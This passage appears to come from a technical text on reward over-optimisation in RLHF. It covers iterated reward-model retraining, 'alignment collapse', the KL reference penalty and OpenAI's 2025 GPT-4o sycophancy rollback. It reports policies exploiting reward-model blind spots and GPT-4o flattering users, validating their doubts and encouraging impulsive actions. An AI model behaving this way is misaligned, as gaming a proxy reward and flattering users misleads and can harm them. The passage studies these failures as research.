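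Wolf and colleagues varied what they carried over between rounds of RLHF. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from the supervised model worked best. After the first round, gold scores fell below zero once KL passed about 200. After four rounds, they stayed positive even at high KL if the policy was restarted each round.

Only part of this improvement came from having more data. Wolf and colleagues also tried training on only the newest comparisons, or on a sample the size of the first dataset drawn from all rounds. Both did worse than pooling all the comparisons but much better than a single round. Comparing the right responses therefore helped even when the number of comparisons stayed the same.

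Continuing from the previous policy was risky because a policy that had over-optimised in an early round tended not to recover, even with a better reward model, partly because its outputs had lost variety. When Wolf and colleagues always continued from the latest policy, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point between the latest policy and its previous starting point worked better, especially with the larger reward model, but did not rescue the worst runs.

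This qualifies Gao and colleagues' formula, which assumes that the policy keeps moving away from its starting point. In Wolf and colleagues' most reliable setting, the policy returns to that point each time, so the distances don't accumulate. Restarting is safer but limits how far the policy can eventually move.

Average scores can hide errors that affect optimisation, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the distributions moved closer together at first and then apart at high KL, which the averages alone did not show.

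### When retraining goes wrong

Retraining the reward model could also make matters worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the policy affects its own future rewards, because its responses become the reward model's next training data. They model this as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then adapts to it. A policy that took this adaptation into account would maximise its current score plus the effect of its responses on its later scores.

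For a single response and a squared-error loss, their simplified version of this term is

$$-\,e(x,y)\,\big\lVert\nabla_\phi \hat r(x,y)\big\rVert^2.$$

The first factor is the reward error, and the second measures how strongly the response's score depends on the reward model's parameters $\phi$. The term penalises overrated responses, because retraining will lower their scores, and gives underrated ones a bonus. Ordinary RLHF omits the term and assumes the current reward model won't change. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy then moves toward the reward model's blind spots and that retraining on the resulting data can reinforce those errors, an outcome they call alignment collapse.

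Honest labels should pull an overrated response's score down, so it is unclear why they would reinforce an error. The reward model's capacity seems to matter. In small simulations with a known true reward, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent that reward, and a larger network substantially improved ordinary iterated RLHF. A model that cannot fit the true reward everywhere may correct its scores in one region while making them worse in another. The theorems on pessimism avoid this problem by assuming that the true reward lies within the model class.

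The correction contains the reward error, which a developer doesn't know. Gauthier and colleagues estimate it from how much the score changed at the last retraining, on the reasoning that a score which has just fallen is probably still too high. They tested both forms on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In each of 500 iterations they drew eight responses per prompt, selected one by its score with or without the correction, and trained the policy on it. A frozen Llama model of the same size supplied the preferences. A different language model then judged the results on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions:

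| Comparison with ordinary iterated RLHF | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction that uses the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from score changes | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version has an unfair advantage over the baseline because only it queries the simulated human when selecting responses. A developer could use only the second version, and the evidence for it is weak. Almost half of its comparisons were ties, and the reported $p$-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.057.

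Gauthier and colleagues' setup also made collapse more likely. They trained only the last layer of the reward model, which limits what it can learn, and they kept updating the same policy throughout, which gave Wolf and colleagues their worst results. The two studies are compatible, because retraining helps when the reward model has enough capacity and accumulated data to correct its mistakes. Neither study shows how often large production systems meet those conditions.

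### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, decided by the 27th that it was misbehaving, and began a full rollback the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

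OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals at once, and the weight given to each affects the result. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in the weights on different reward signals can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 1.0. The candid answer has the higher total as long as user ratings carry less than about 44% of the weight. Just above that threshold, an effective optimiser moves towards the flattering answer. Every update could raise the combined reward, and no step would violate an improvement theorem.

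OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the model because the other results were good. It has since said it will treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a release and give more weight to hands-on testing.

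The GPT-4o case is harder to fix than the gold-model experiments suggest. In those experiments, the remedy for a bad proxy is more data from the judge. With GPT-4o, the misleading signal came from real users, and collecting more of their ratings would have measured the same preference for agreeable answers more precisely. Users' immediate reactions were themselves a proxy for something like whether the advice served them well.

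The GPT-4o episode can't show that the true reward rose and then fell during training, which is what over-optimisation means. Nobody measured a true reward, and OpenAI's account contains no reward scores or KL distances. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of several changes made together, without an experiment that removes them one at a time. The reward may have been badly chosen from the start, in which case gentler optimisation would only have made the same behaviour milder.

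### Who still uses the reference penalty

The reference penalty is still part of standard RLHF. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents PPO's clipped updates and a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model as the usual method. It also advises checking the final system with new human judgements and adversarial prompts, since a high reward-model score is not enough.

Recipes for reasoning models, which learn largely from problems with checkable answers, differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. DeepSeek's R1 report of 2025 includes it in the training objective. *DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University the same year, drops it on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, also from 2025, gives a reason closer to the theory: the penalty keeps the policy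 where a learned reward model is accurate, but a rule that checks the final answer doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

The argument for dropping the penalty doesn't carry over to rewards learned from human preferences. Gao and colleagues' result doesn't support dropping it there either, because they could watch the gold score and see where to stop. A developer without such a score has to limit how far the policy moves by some other means or keep buying new human judgements.

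Iterated RLHF offers a compromise in which, as Gauthier and colleagues note, a developer can measure KL from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. This lets the policy move further from the original, but any flaws in the previous policy become part of the new reference. In Wolf and colleagues' failed runs, collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model in every round did not undo the inherited over-optimisation.
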